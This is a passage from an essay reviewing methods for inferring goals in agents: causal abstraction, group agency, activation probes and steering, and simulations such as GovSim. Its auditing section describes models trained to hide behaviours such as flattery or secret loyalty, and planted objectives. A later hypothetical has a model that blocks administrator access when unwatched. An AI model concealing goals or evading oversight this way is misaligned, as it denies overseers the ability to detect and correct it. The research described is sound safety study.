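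The next step is to decide when a simple model may replace a detailed one. Causal abstraction requires the two models to agree about the effects of interventions. The researcher decides which detailed variables correspond to each simple one, then specifies how to translate their values (τ) and how to translate changes to their mechanisms (ω). For every change *y* that ω can translate, the models must satisfy

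$$\mathbb{P}_{S(M;\,y)}\big(\tau(V)\big) = \mathbb{P}_{S(M^*;\,\omega(y))}\big(V^*\big)$$

*M* is the detailed model with variables *V*, and *M*\* is the simple model with variables *V*\*. *S* is the set of all combinations of mutually consistent mechanisms, such as the equilibria of a game. We must get the same result whether we change the detailed model and then simplify the outcome, or simplify the change and then make it in the simple model. A *strong* abstraction also requires every possible change in the simple model to correspond to some change in the detailed one.

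The simple model of the scout and the runner leaves out the scout. The runner is on the same ice as Kenton and colleagues' mouse, where going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. The scout forecasts these chances correctly, so the runner goes right. If we move the cheese so that the chances swap, the forecasts swap too and the runner goes left. A single mouse that wanted cheese and knew the odds would make the same choices, however we changed the ice or the cheese. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for a one-step actor-critic system, and show that the utility of the single agent in the simple model is the actual reward.

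The proof relies on the critic being accurate about actions the actor doesn't take, but the critic's utility doesn't require this. Suppose the scout correctly forecasts 0.3 for left but wrongly forecasts 0.2 for right. The runner goes left, so the scout never loses any sugar for its error. Each mouse is doing as well as it can given what the other does, but the pair gets cheese 30% of the time instead of the 70% it would get by going right. Real actor-critic systems can get stuck in a similar way if they don't explore enough.

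### A shared goal is not enough

Kenton and colleagues' method has difficulty distinguishing agents that share a goal. In one of their examples, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can learn only by watching. Both have the same utility, so the method assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake, which they attribute to a violation of one of the method's assumptions, and hope to correct it in later work.

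Jørgensen and colleagues show that agents with the same utility function may not form a collective agent. To adapt their example, suppose two mice share all their food and can open a box only if they both push it at the same time. The left box contains one piece of cheese and the right box contains two.

| | B pushes left | B pushes right |
|---|---|---|
| A pushes left | 1 | 0 |
| A pushes right | 0 | 2 |

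If both mice push the left-hand box, neither can do better by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent that controlled both mice would always choose the right-hand box. The abstraction therefore fails, because the detailed model has two solutions in which each mouse consistently picks one box, while the simple model has only one.

We can also see this with MEG. Given that B always pushes left, A gets the maximum score of 0.69 nats for always pushing left too, and the same is true of B given A. But if we treat the pair as one agent with four possible joint actions, it scores only 0.04 nats out of a possible 1.39. The scout and the runner are the reverse case, since the pair pursues cheese but neither member does. We therefore can't infer a group's goal from its members' goals, or vice versa.

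The outcome depends on how the mice reason. If each mouse chooses as though the other will adapt to its choice, which Jørgensen and colleagues call *first mover rationality*, both will push the right box. The pair then behaves exactly like a single agent that wants as much food as possible.

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) uses a different standard, Pareto efficiency. A group's choice is Pareto-efficient if no member could do better without another doing worse. The paper shows how to check, by solving a linear program, whether any suitable utility functions would make a group's observed choices efficient. If so, the method reconstructs such functions, as the paper demonstrates on a simulated group of drones. The members don't need to share a goal. If we know that the mice want food, the pair at the left box also fails this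 standard, since both would eat more at the right box.

### Ruling out a group agent

For safety, it may be more useful to show that a group is not an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues' Proposition 16 gives one set of conditions under which a variable in the simple model can't be a non-trivial agent:

1. The simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
2. The simple model preserves every difference in what the variable observes.
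3. The parts that make up the variable have fixed mechanisms, which never respond to changes in other mechanisms.

If the parts of a group never change their policies, the group can't change its policy either. Because the abstraction is strong, any two sets of circumstances in the simple model correspond to circumstances in the detailed model, where the parts follow the same policies in both cases. If the translation keeps all the information about what the parts observe, the group must also follow the same policy in both.

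The second condition rules out cases where an agent only appears to adapt. Suppose a mouse always follows a strong smell of cheese and moves at random when the smell is weak. If our model includes only which side the smell comes from, a switch to milder cheese will look like a change of policy. The mouse has followed the same rule throughout, but our model left out the strength of the smell.

The proposition works in only one direction, so members that do adapt may or may not form a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues leave a fuller theory of when collective agents emerge to future work.

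### Voting countries

People often speak of what a country wants. To find out when this is a good way to predict its behaviour, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens gain from some pollution at home, but they lose from too much of it and from the world total. The simple model replaces each country's citizens with one agent whose utility function has the same form:

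$$U_c = A_c\,q_c - B_c\,q_c^2 - D_c\,Q^2$$

Here *q*_c is the country's pollution and *Q* is the total for all five countries. If each country makes its best response to the others, then

$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q$$

The researchers then reduced how much citizens gain from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. To estimate D_c/B_c, they changed only the preferences of people in other countries and measured how the country responded to the total. They also trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to predict A_c/B_c from the changes in citizens' preferences. They tested the model on 500 new sets of changes, under three voting rules:

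- **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG):** Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make it worthwhile to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens.
- **Median voting:** The country adopts the median of its citizens' votes.
- **Random dictator:** A citizen drawn at random decides for the country.

The table shows the average error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the pollution level from before any preferences changed. For the random dictator, that level is an average over many draws.

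| Voting rule | Error of the model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

VCG was bound to do well because it maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities, which has exactly the form the researchers assumed for a country's utility function. The simple model is therefore an exact abstraction, and the remaining error comes from the neural network. The result for median voting is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that a country using it would behave as if it had such a utility function.

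Under a random dictator, each country behaves like a perfectly rational agent with its dictator's utility function, once we know who the dictator is. But a different citizen may decide next time, so the citizens' preferences as a whole don't determine a stable goal for the country. No model could predict the outcome accurately without knowing which citizen had been drawn.

These results also depend on the assumptions that the outcome of the votes is a Nash equilibrium among all 1,000 citizens and that changing citizens' preferences affects A_c/B_c but not D_c/B_c. Jørgensen and colleagues know that the second assumption holds for VCG, but not for median voting. They chose the ranges for the citizens' preferences by hand and describe the simulation as a proof of concept that puts simplicity before realism.

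The baseline is also weak, because it ignores the changes in preferences. A neural network that predicted pollution directly from those changes, without treating countries as agents, might have done just as well. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices includes a mechanical alternative of this kind. The simulation lacks one, so it shows that treating countries as agents can predict their behaviour well under some voting rules, but not that it predicts better than other approaches.

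### What the observer still has to choose

In their objection about several agents, Rajcic and Søgaard assume that we want to know each agent's goal. We can use causal abstraction to test for a shared goal, sometimes without modelling every interaction between the members. But to show that an abstraction is valid, we still have to work out or observe how the whole group responds to changes. In the simulation, the researchers had to find equilibria for a thousand voters before they could replace the voters with five countries.

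The observer also has to choose which variables to include in the model. If the model of the mouse on ice leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position appears to be its final goal. Kenton and colleagues advise using only variables that we know how to measure and change, which helps, but many sets of variables meet this requirement.

A tester also has to choose the form of the utility function. If the model of the countries had predicted badly under median voting, the countries might still have been agents with a more complicated utility function. But if the test allowed any utility function, it could not rule out any group, because every group's behaviour fits some function.

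The standard of rationality matters for the same reason. The two mice at the left box are not one agent by the usual standard, under which an agent picks the best of its four joint actions. With the same food-seeking goal and the same behaviour, they would count as one agent if we only required that the pair couldn't do better by changing one mouse's move. This is a version of the frame-dependence that Abel and colleagues describe for single agents.

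### Groups of language models

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies List and Pettit's theory to AI, suggesting that a fully automated company could have goals distinct from those of the agents within it. Jørgensen and colleagues propose using their framework on groups of language models, but don't test it on any. Other researchers have measured related properties of such groups.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks for a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company. The teams were better at achieving business goals but kept less closely to their ethical guidelines. The transcripts suggest that agents working on a small part of the problem lost sight of the ethical constraints on the whole, and that well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. From the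 results alone, we might instead conclude that a team cared more about profit than its members did. We could test the first explanation by reminding every agent of the constraints. If the team then complied, the problem was probably how it passed on information, not a goal of its own.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that such studies don't establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. A group's bad behaviour may therefore come partly from its members. The paper also describes agents that shared a cooperative objective but came to pursue conflicting goals after communicating privately, which made the group perform worse. As with the two mice and the boxes, giving every member the same goal did not make the group pursue it well.

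*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) examines whether a group works as a unit. Ten agents played a guessing game without seeing one another's guesses or knowing the size of the group. They learned only whether the group's result was too high or too low. The paper measured *synergy*, information that the agents carry jointly but not separately, and *redundancy*, information that they have in common. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), the two measures predicted success only in combination. Groups coordinated better when their agents were told to think about the others. Synergy and redundancy can show that a group is integrated, but they can't identify its goal, which the experimenter had set in this case.

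A test based on causal abstraction would require changing parts of a group and observing how the whole responds. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the type of change affects how much each agent appears to contribute to a team. In teams with a coordinator, removing agents made a few of them look essential, while replacing the model behind each agent spread the credit much more evenly. They also found that a language model could not reliably predict the effect of removing an agent. Its predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases on tasks based on Minecraft.

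Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that their framework could apply to debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Debate could fail if the debaters colluded and effectively became one agent with a different goal. Proposition 16 might help to rule this out, but it is awkward to apply to language models. A trained model's weights usually stay fixed during a debate, so each debater has a fixed mechanism if we treat the whole conversation as something it observes. The proposition then requires the simple model to preserve every difference between conversations, so it can simplify very little.

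## Does looking inside the agent settle which goal it has?

When the mouse walks away from the cheese, we can't tell from its movements whether it dislikes cheese or has misread the smell. We could tell if we could read from its brain where it thought the cheese was.

The earlier example of uncertain beliefs shows how much this could help. When we had no idea which side the mouse thought the cheese was on, seeing it move right left the probability that it wanted cheese at 50%. If a brain scan that is correct 90% of the time indicates that the mouse believed the cheese was on the right, the same calculation raises that probability to 74%.

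Researchers can record every number inside a neural network. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read information from a network's activations or weights. Arghal and colleagues use probes on GPT-OSS-20B to supplement their behavioural tests.

### The model's behaviour in the grids

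The grids had 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from open spaces to mazes. The model could see the whole grid and was told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The researchers also tried hiding parts of the grid, but then even the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced its steps and walked into known dead ends. Such failures would have made it hard to tell whether a model was unable to reach the goal or wasn't trying to.

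The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97% in the smallest grids to 79% in the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 67% in mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid made no significant difference, and neither did swapping the start and the goal. This suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. However, if the start and goal positions were already random, a habit of moving left would help in some grids and hurt in others, so comparing the original and transformed grids might not reveal it.

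When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. It sometimes collected the key even in grids without a door. In a third kind of grid, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up this key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in matching grids without a key.

### Reading its map of the grid

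To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason, and again just before it answered. They trained a probe to use these activations and a square's coordinates to predict whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Repeating this for every square produces a map of the grid as the model represents it.

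The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. A simpler linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, identified at most 39%. The first probe's maps were blurred. Arghal and colleagues report that in the largest grids, it labelled the true goal square as a goal 87% of the time, but only 7% of the squares it labelled as goals were correct. Its single best guess for the position of the goal or the agent was still less than two squares off on average.

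They then worked out the best move on each decoded map and compared it with the model's actual move.

| Squares a side | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes on the real grid that were optimal on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

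On average, 58% of the model's mistakes were sensible moves according to the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of its failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

I think the table supports this less strongly than it seems to. The real grid explains the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map at every size, so the map is only a rough guide to what the model acted on. A mistake can also look optimal on an incorrect map by chance, because in an open grid two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to any given goal. When the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, the maps explained more moves than the real grid did, but each move also had more chances to count as optimal.

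Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time when applied before the model reasoned and 66.5% when applied afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. It predicted sequences of five or more moves better before reasoning, when it got the first five all right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do this in 0.1% of cases, but a probe that had only learned common sequences would also beat guessing, because paths often continue in a straight line.

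The probe's accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the layout of the grid to representing the next move. The model also still has access to the grid in its prompt, so it may not need to keep a copy of the map in the activations that were probed.

All these probes detect beliefs and plans, but none directly detects a desire. A mouse that avoids cheese also has to know where the cheese is, so finding a representation of the cheese's location in its brain wouldn't show that it wants any. To infer the goal, we still have to compare what the agent believes with what it does.

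### Information the agent has but doesn't use

That comparison assumes the agent acts on the information we have read. A mouse's nose might register cheese on the right while the part of its brain that controls its legs doesn't use the signal. Researchers test for this by changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

Arghal and colleagues tried this by copying activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. If the copied activations determined the model's choice, the model should have made the move that suited the other grid. Replacing one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts, whereas replacing all the layers at once always did. But replacing all the layers for the tokens that describe the grid is close to showing the model a different grid. The information that guides the model's moves therefore seems to be spread across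 layers, and the experiment doesn't show which part of it matters.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied the same model in a 9-by-9 grid with a key and a door. They used probes to estimate the probability *q*(*s*) that the model assigned to each state *s*, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each state, *g*(*s*). The belief-action gap of an action *a* is the value the model gives up by not taking the best action according to its own beliefs:

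$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

Here *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Suppose the mouse is 75% sure that the cheese is on the right, and values getting it at +1 and missing it at −1. Going right then has an expected value of 0.5 and going left has an expected value of −0.5, so the gap is 0 if the mouse goes right and 1 if it goes left.

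Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after, even though the model's position became harder to decode. Reasoning seems to have brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. But in held-out test states, the estimated values predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after. Part of the early gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the model valued. Okcu and colleagues also had to infer those values from behaviour, using the same soft-optimal formula as MEG, so looking inside the model did not replace the behavioural test.

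They then tried to change the model's choice. When they added a sentence to its reasoning recommending its second-favourite move, the model switched its choice every time if it was less than 70% sure of the move it would eventually make, and 62.5% of the time if it was at least 95% sure. Changing its activations had much less effect. They pushed the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens in a direction associated with another move, a technique called *steering*. This produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than pushing in a random direction. Completely replacing those tokens' activations worked in 20.8% of cases. One possible reason is that the model could still read the rest of its reasoning, which they had left unchanged.

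Okcu and colleagues point out that a model may still use the information even when an edit fails. As *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains, the best direction for reading a concept from activations can differ from the one researchers often use for steering, which is the average difference in activations between examples with and without the concept. A successful edit can also mislead. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) notes that an edit may produce the right behaviour without recreating any activation that the model naturally uses.

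### Edits that redirect the agent

Other experiments have had more success. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner, so its behaviour in training fitted both the goal of reaching the cheese and the goal of reaching the corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Using three distances in the maze, the researchers could predict with 82% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71% for always predicting that it would.

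Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 groups of activations halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced these activations with ones from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, this changed the network's preferred move at the fork between the routes to the cheese and the corner in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself steered the network better, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways they had not found.

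In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to a desire. They had two language models choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to calculate a utility for each task, and trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from activations. On unseen tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. When they told a model in its prompt that it adored cheese, the probe scored tasks about cheese higher.

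The researchers then added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. In Gemma, this could move the probability of choosing a task from about 1% to about 99%, while a random direction had no effect. This result is much better evidence of a preference than a decoded map, because the same quantity predicts the choice and controls it.

The direction favours different tasks depending on the role the model is playing. As an ordinary assistant, Gemma gave harmless tasks higher scores than harmful ones, but the order reversed when a prompt made it play an evil character. A researcher who measured its preferences only as an assistant could be badly wrong about its preferences as the evil character. Gilg and colleagues also needed the model's choices to train the probe, so if those choices were misleading, the probe could be too.

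### One goal, many mechanisms

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals at all. Their main objection is that very different mechanisms can produce the same goal, which is known as *multiple realisability*. Two mice may both want cheese although their brains are wired differently, and one mouse may have several mechanisms for finding it. A probe that recognises one mechanism could miss the others.

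To test whether a network's weights reveal its goal, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clusters of points, but the clusters differed between tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to identify a network's task from its raw weights. With enough networks for a reliable result, the probes did no better than chance. They acknowledge that the type of probe might be responsible, but they think the deeper reason is that networks do not encode their goals directly.

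A network with only two weights suggests another explanation. Suppose it multiplies the direction of the smell by one weight and then the other, and goes towards the cheese if the result is positive.

| First weight | Second weight | Product | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | Seeks cheese |
| −2 | −3 | 6 | Seeks cheese |
| 2 | −3 | −6 | Avoids cheese |
| −2 | 3 | −6 | Avoids cheese |

No linear probe can separate the seekers from the avoiders, because each weight is positive in one seeker and one avoider. But we can tell them apart by multiplying the two weights. A non-linear probe could learn this rule, but the task is much harder in larger networks. If a network has ten units in its middle layer, we can arrange them in more than 3.6 million orders without changing what the network does. A set of 1,000 examples would cover very few of these orders.

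The weights fully determine how a network responds to any input, so they must contain the difference between the tasks. We could also find this difference by giving the network a few points and looking at its answers. The experiment therefore shows only that a simple probe works poorly on raw weights when every network has its own internal arrangement.

Arghal and colleagues avoid this problem by training and testing their probes on activations from a single model, so the probes don't have to recognise how another model would represent the same grid. Xu and Rivera's classifier did compare different models, but they had all started from the same one, so their internal arrangements were probably similar. The objection is more serious for a universal goal detector, because researchers may have to train new probes for every model.

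One system can also realise the same goal through several mechanisms, as the maze network does. Mini and colleagues could partly control the network through the mechanisms they had found, but other mechanisms continued to respond to the real cheese. Someone who disabled only the known mechanisms would be wrong to assume that the goal had gone.

### Goals that depend on the world outside

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that an agent may not fully represent its own goal. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is only aware of looking for something yellow. Similarly, an astronaut heading for the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, whether she knows it or not. If a goal depends partly on the environment, we can't identify it from even a complete description of the agent's internal workings. The same is true of Dennett's thermostat, which could just as well control a water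 tank.

Looking inside the mouse would still be useful, because it would correct our description of the goal. If every yellow object in the mouse's grid is cheese, "it wants cheese" and "it wants something yellow" predict the same behaviour there. If we found that the mouse's brain tracks only colour, we would expect the mouse to chase a yellow plastic block, and we could then test this.

The astronaut's case is different because the Evening Star is Venus, so no experiment could send her to one without the other. But if she doesn't know this, the two descriptions may still predict different behaviour. If someone told her that the mission to Venus was cancelled, for example, she might keep preparing to go to the Evening Star. A probe might show which description she uses, but we would need astronomy to know where she will end up.

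### Neurons that track progress

Rajcic and Søgaard support their view with a study of real mice, *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues, 2024). Thirsty mice learned to visit four places in a small maze in a repeating loop, getting water at each one. The places changed from task to task, but the loop always had four. After enough practice, mice that had just found the fourth place in a new task often went straight back to the first, although they had never made that trip for a reward before.

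The researchers recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex, a region involved in planning. Of these neurons, 74% responded to the mouse's progress towards its next reward, wherever the reward was and however long the route. One neuron might fire at the start of every trip and another just before every arrival. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the mice don't need to represent a goal explicitly to reach it, and that probes for specific goals may therefore find nothing.

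That is a fair conclusion about these neurons taken alone, because their activity tracks how close a mouse is to a reward but not which reward it is. But El-Gaby and colleagues also found that some of the neurons were tied to particular places. Such a neuron might fire at a fixed stage after the mouse was rewarded at a certain place, whatever route the mouse had taken since. Their activity helped predict whether the mouse would return to that place, sometimes tens of seconds later, even after the researchers accounted for its choices in the previous ten rounds.

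The mice therefore seem to have information about specific destinations, but someone looking for a single "goal neuron" would miss it. The study did not test whether this activity causes the mice to go to those destinations. El-Gaby and colleagues suggest testing this by switching the neurons on artificially and seeing whether the mice change course.

### Finding a goal that nobody stated

Arghal and colleagues told the model what the goal was and marked it with a G in the prompt. They then trained a probe on thousands of examples labelled with the G's position. Finding a goal that nobody has stated is much harder, because we don't know what to train the probe to look for. The useless key would have been a good test. If the model had acquired a goal of collecting keys, probes for the model's position, destination and next moves might not have revealed it.

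Researchers study this problem by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 had ten guesses at each model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts by chatting with the models, and in 58% when another model helped by writing many different texts for the tested model to continue.

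Tools that read or changed activations helped less. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%, but they made almost no difference on models trained with examples of the behaviour. One tool, meant to steer the models towards honesty, reduced the overall rate to 22%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal useful evidence and still not help, because the investigator didn't use the tool enough or couldn't tell the evidence from noise.

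Some newer methods look more promising. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) turns activations into plain-language descriptions without labelled examples. It reports that investigators using these descriptions did better than others at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) instead trains an add-on that makes models report what they have learned. The add-on found 59% of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench, compared with 44% for the best tool that works on a model's internals. But a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that current tools for reading activations give AI investigators no clear advantage.

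Once researchers know where to look, they can sometimes remove a hidden goal. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models with planted objectives, such as promoting an invented brand of dessert. Suppressing the internal features linked to an objective reduced the share of relevant answers that showed it from 100% to zero, without making it appear in unrelated answers. However, the researchers found these features by comparing answers to prompts they knew would bring out the objective with answers to prompts that would not. An investigator who did not already suspect the objective would not know which prompts to compare.

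Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary greatly with how researchers planted the behaviour, and that it's unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviours will also find natural ones.

### How much it helps with each difficulty

Internal evidence helps most when we are unsure what an agent believes. Bellot and colleagues' bounds were wide because different world models fitted the same behaviour. A probe might rule out some of those models, but only if it revealed what the agent expects to happen after a change, which is harder than finding where the agent thinks the goal is.

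Looking inside the agent helps with some underspecified goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's mouse that follows the smell whatever it wants would presumably lack an internal quantity that rises with the value of each option, which Gemma seems to have. The mouse that hates cheese but always picks what it likes least is harder to rule out. If a mouse's brain gives each move a number and the mouse picks the highest, we could reverse the sign of every number and have it pick the lowest, and it would make the same moves. To decide whether the reversed numbers stand for liking or disliking, we still have to assume something about how wanting leads to action.

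Looking inside can also help show how fine-grained a goal is. If nothing in the mouse's brain distinguishes cheddar from gouda, the mouse can't be choosing between them by type. If its brain does distinguish them, the mouse may still not care which it gets, just as we can tell two brands of water apart without preferring one. We would then have to check whether the difference affects its choices.

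If a mouse with a rival walks away from the cheese, a probe could help us tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, without our having to solve the game the two are playing. But probing each member of a group can miss a goal that belongs to the group. Even a perfect probe would find no desire for cheese in the scout or the runner, although the pair reliably pursues it.

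## Should tests for goals give way to simulation?

Rajcic and Søgaard also have a general argument against behavioural tests, which would still apply if researchers solved all the particular difficulties. It goes roughly as follows:

1. We may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict or explain its behaviour.
2. Several attributions can each predict successfully in their own contexts, and they are then equally valid.
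3. Nothing about the system therefore makes one of them its true goal.
4. A goal-directedness score therefore shows only how the system relates to the framework we use to observe it, not an underlying property of the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that researchers should instead put agents in realistic simulations and watch what they do, without assigning goals to them.

### Can a relation be objective?

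A score that describes a relation can still be objective. Whether a key fits a lock depends on both the key and the lock, but it isn't a matter of opinion. The same is true of a MEG score once the framework is fixed, as in the comparison of cheddar and gouda.

The score also depends on the mouse. If we replace the mouse that follows the smell four times in five with one that always follows it, and keep everything else the same, the score rises from 0.19 to 0.69 nats.

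Rajcic and Søgaard add that if we look for intentional behaviour, we will find it. This is true if we allow any goal, but not if we choose the goal first. For example, the left-turner scores 0 for cheese however long we watch it. But they are right that a score means nothing until we state the framework, just as agency depends on the frame.

### When two attributions are equally good

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains how far he accepts the second premise, which comes from his own view. He imagines a picture made of 900 dots that form alternating black and white bars, with some dots the wrong colour. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found that description.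 The most efficient list of exceptions takes about 730 bits when a quarter of the dots are wrong, and describing the bars saves nothing when half are wrong.

We can apply the same standard to the mouse. A record of 900 moves, each left or right, also takes 900 bits. If we know where the cheese was each time, and the mouse follows the smell 80% of the time, we need to record only the moves that depart from the cheese hypothesis, which takes about 650 bits. The saving of 250 bits is the MEG score of 0.19 nats per move, converted to bits and multiplied by 900. The mouse's pursuit of cheese is therefore a real pattern in Dennett's sense, as long as stating the hypothesis takes fewer than 250 bits.

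Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one that also predicts some of the errors. Both can make money by betting on what comes next. Brown is right more often, but Jones can work out his bets faster and make more of them. Which pattern is more useful depends on how much effort we can put into predicting and how serious our mistakes would be.

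Dennett concedes that two interpretations of a person could tie. Jones and Brown might interpret the same person differently, each be right in some of the cases where they disagree, and learn nothing from those cases that would improve either interpretation. The choice would then be up to the observer. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thinks this understates the problem, because the two scales never lead to different predictions about the weather.

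He therefore accepts the critics' third step for some cases, but denies that the pattern exists only in the observer's mind. Both interpretations predict better than chance, unlike astrology.

Ties of this kind may be too rare to support the argument. Suppose the grid also has a warm patch, which is on the same side as the cheese in half the runs and on the opposite side in the rest. The mouse goes to them 80% of the time when they are together, and chooses each equally often when they are apart. "It wants cheese" and "it wants warmth" both score 0.046 nats, and each predicts correctly half the time when they disagree. But "it wants both equally" scores 0.096, so the tie only showed that we had left out a better attribution. New settings can also break ties. If we remove the warm patch, a mouse that wants only warmth has no reason to go to the cheese.

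Dennett agrees that one interpretation will often win as evidence accumulates, but thinks this need not always happen. Even when one would win, the evidence that decides between them may be hard to get in practice. Suppose one hypothesis is that a language model wants to do its tasks, and another is that it also wants to do them but will block administrator access when nobody is watching. The two could make the same predictions for thousands of ordinary tasks and differ only in the case that matters. An average score like MEG would barely separate them, so a researcher would have to construct that case deliberately.

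Rajcic and Søgaard's practical position is milder than their main argument. They say they are open to the view that goal-directedness scores are useful tools that rely on simplifying assumptions, but they ask researchers to make those assumptions prominent and to use the scores only in suitable settings. For the mouse, that would mean stating the utility function, the variables, the situations tested and the kind of mistakes the model allows.

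### Watching agents in simulations

Instead of testing for goals, Rajcic and Søgaard propose "rolling the tape", which means letting a system act and seeing what happens. This would be irresponsible with a dangerous system in the real world, so they recommend a controlled environment, like a flight simulator for pilots. Researchers could record whether agents persist, how they respond to norms and what effects they have, without assuming that the agents have goals. Rajcic and Søgaard prefer this to reading agents' reasoning logs because they think such readings are subjective and show only the harm that readers imagine.

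Computing MEG for most AI systems would already take a simulation, so the disagreement is about whether to fit a goal to the results.

Rajcic and Søgaard cite one early example, a simulation called GovSim. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put five copies of a language model in charge of a shared resource. In one scenario, the agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they privately choose how much to catch, see what the others caught, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the agents catch 50 tons from a full lake, it recovers completely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish die out. Two other scenarios use the same mathematics but involve sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

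The researchers ran each model five times in each scenario and recorded how often the resource lasted the full 12 months. It lasted in 53% of runs with GPT-4o, the best model, 47% with Claude 3 Opus and 40% with GPT-4-turbo. It never lasted with eight of the 13 models in the main comparison. Several of those models used up everything in the first month, so each agent got an average of 20 tons instead of the 120 it could have had over the year.

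We can describe these results without attributing any goals, but they don't explain why the fish died out. An agent that takes too much may be greedy, or it may not foresee the consequences. To find out which, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the resource would shrink. The resource then lasted four months longer on average. A purely greedy agent would have had little reason to use this information, so the result suggests that many of the agents had failed to work out the limit. Models that were better at calculating the limit in separate tests also kept the resource going longer, which supports this explanation. But the added sentence may also have hinted at what the researchers wanted.

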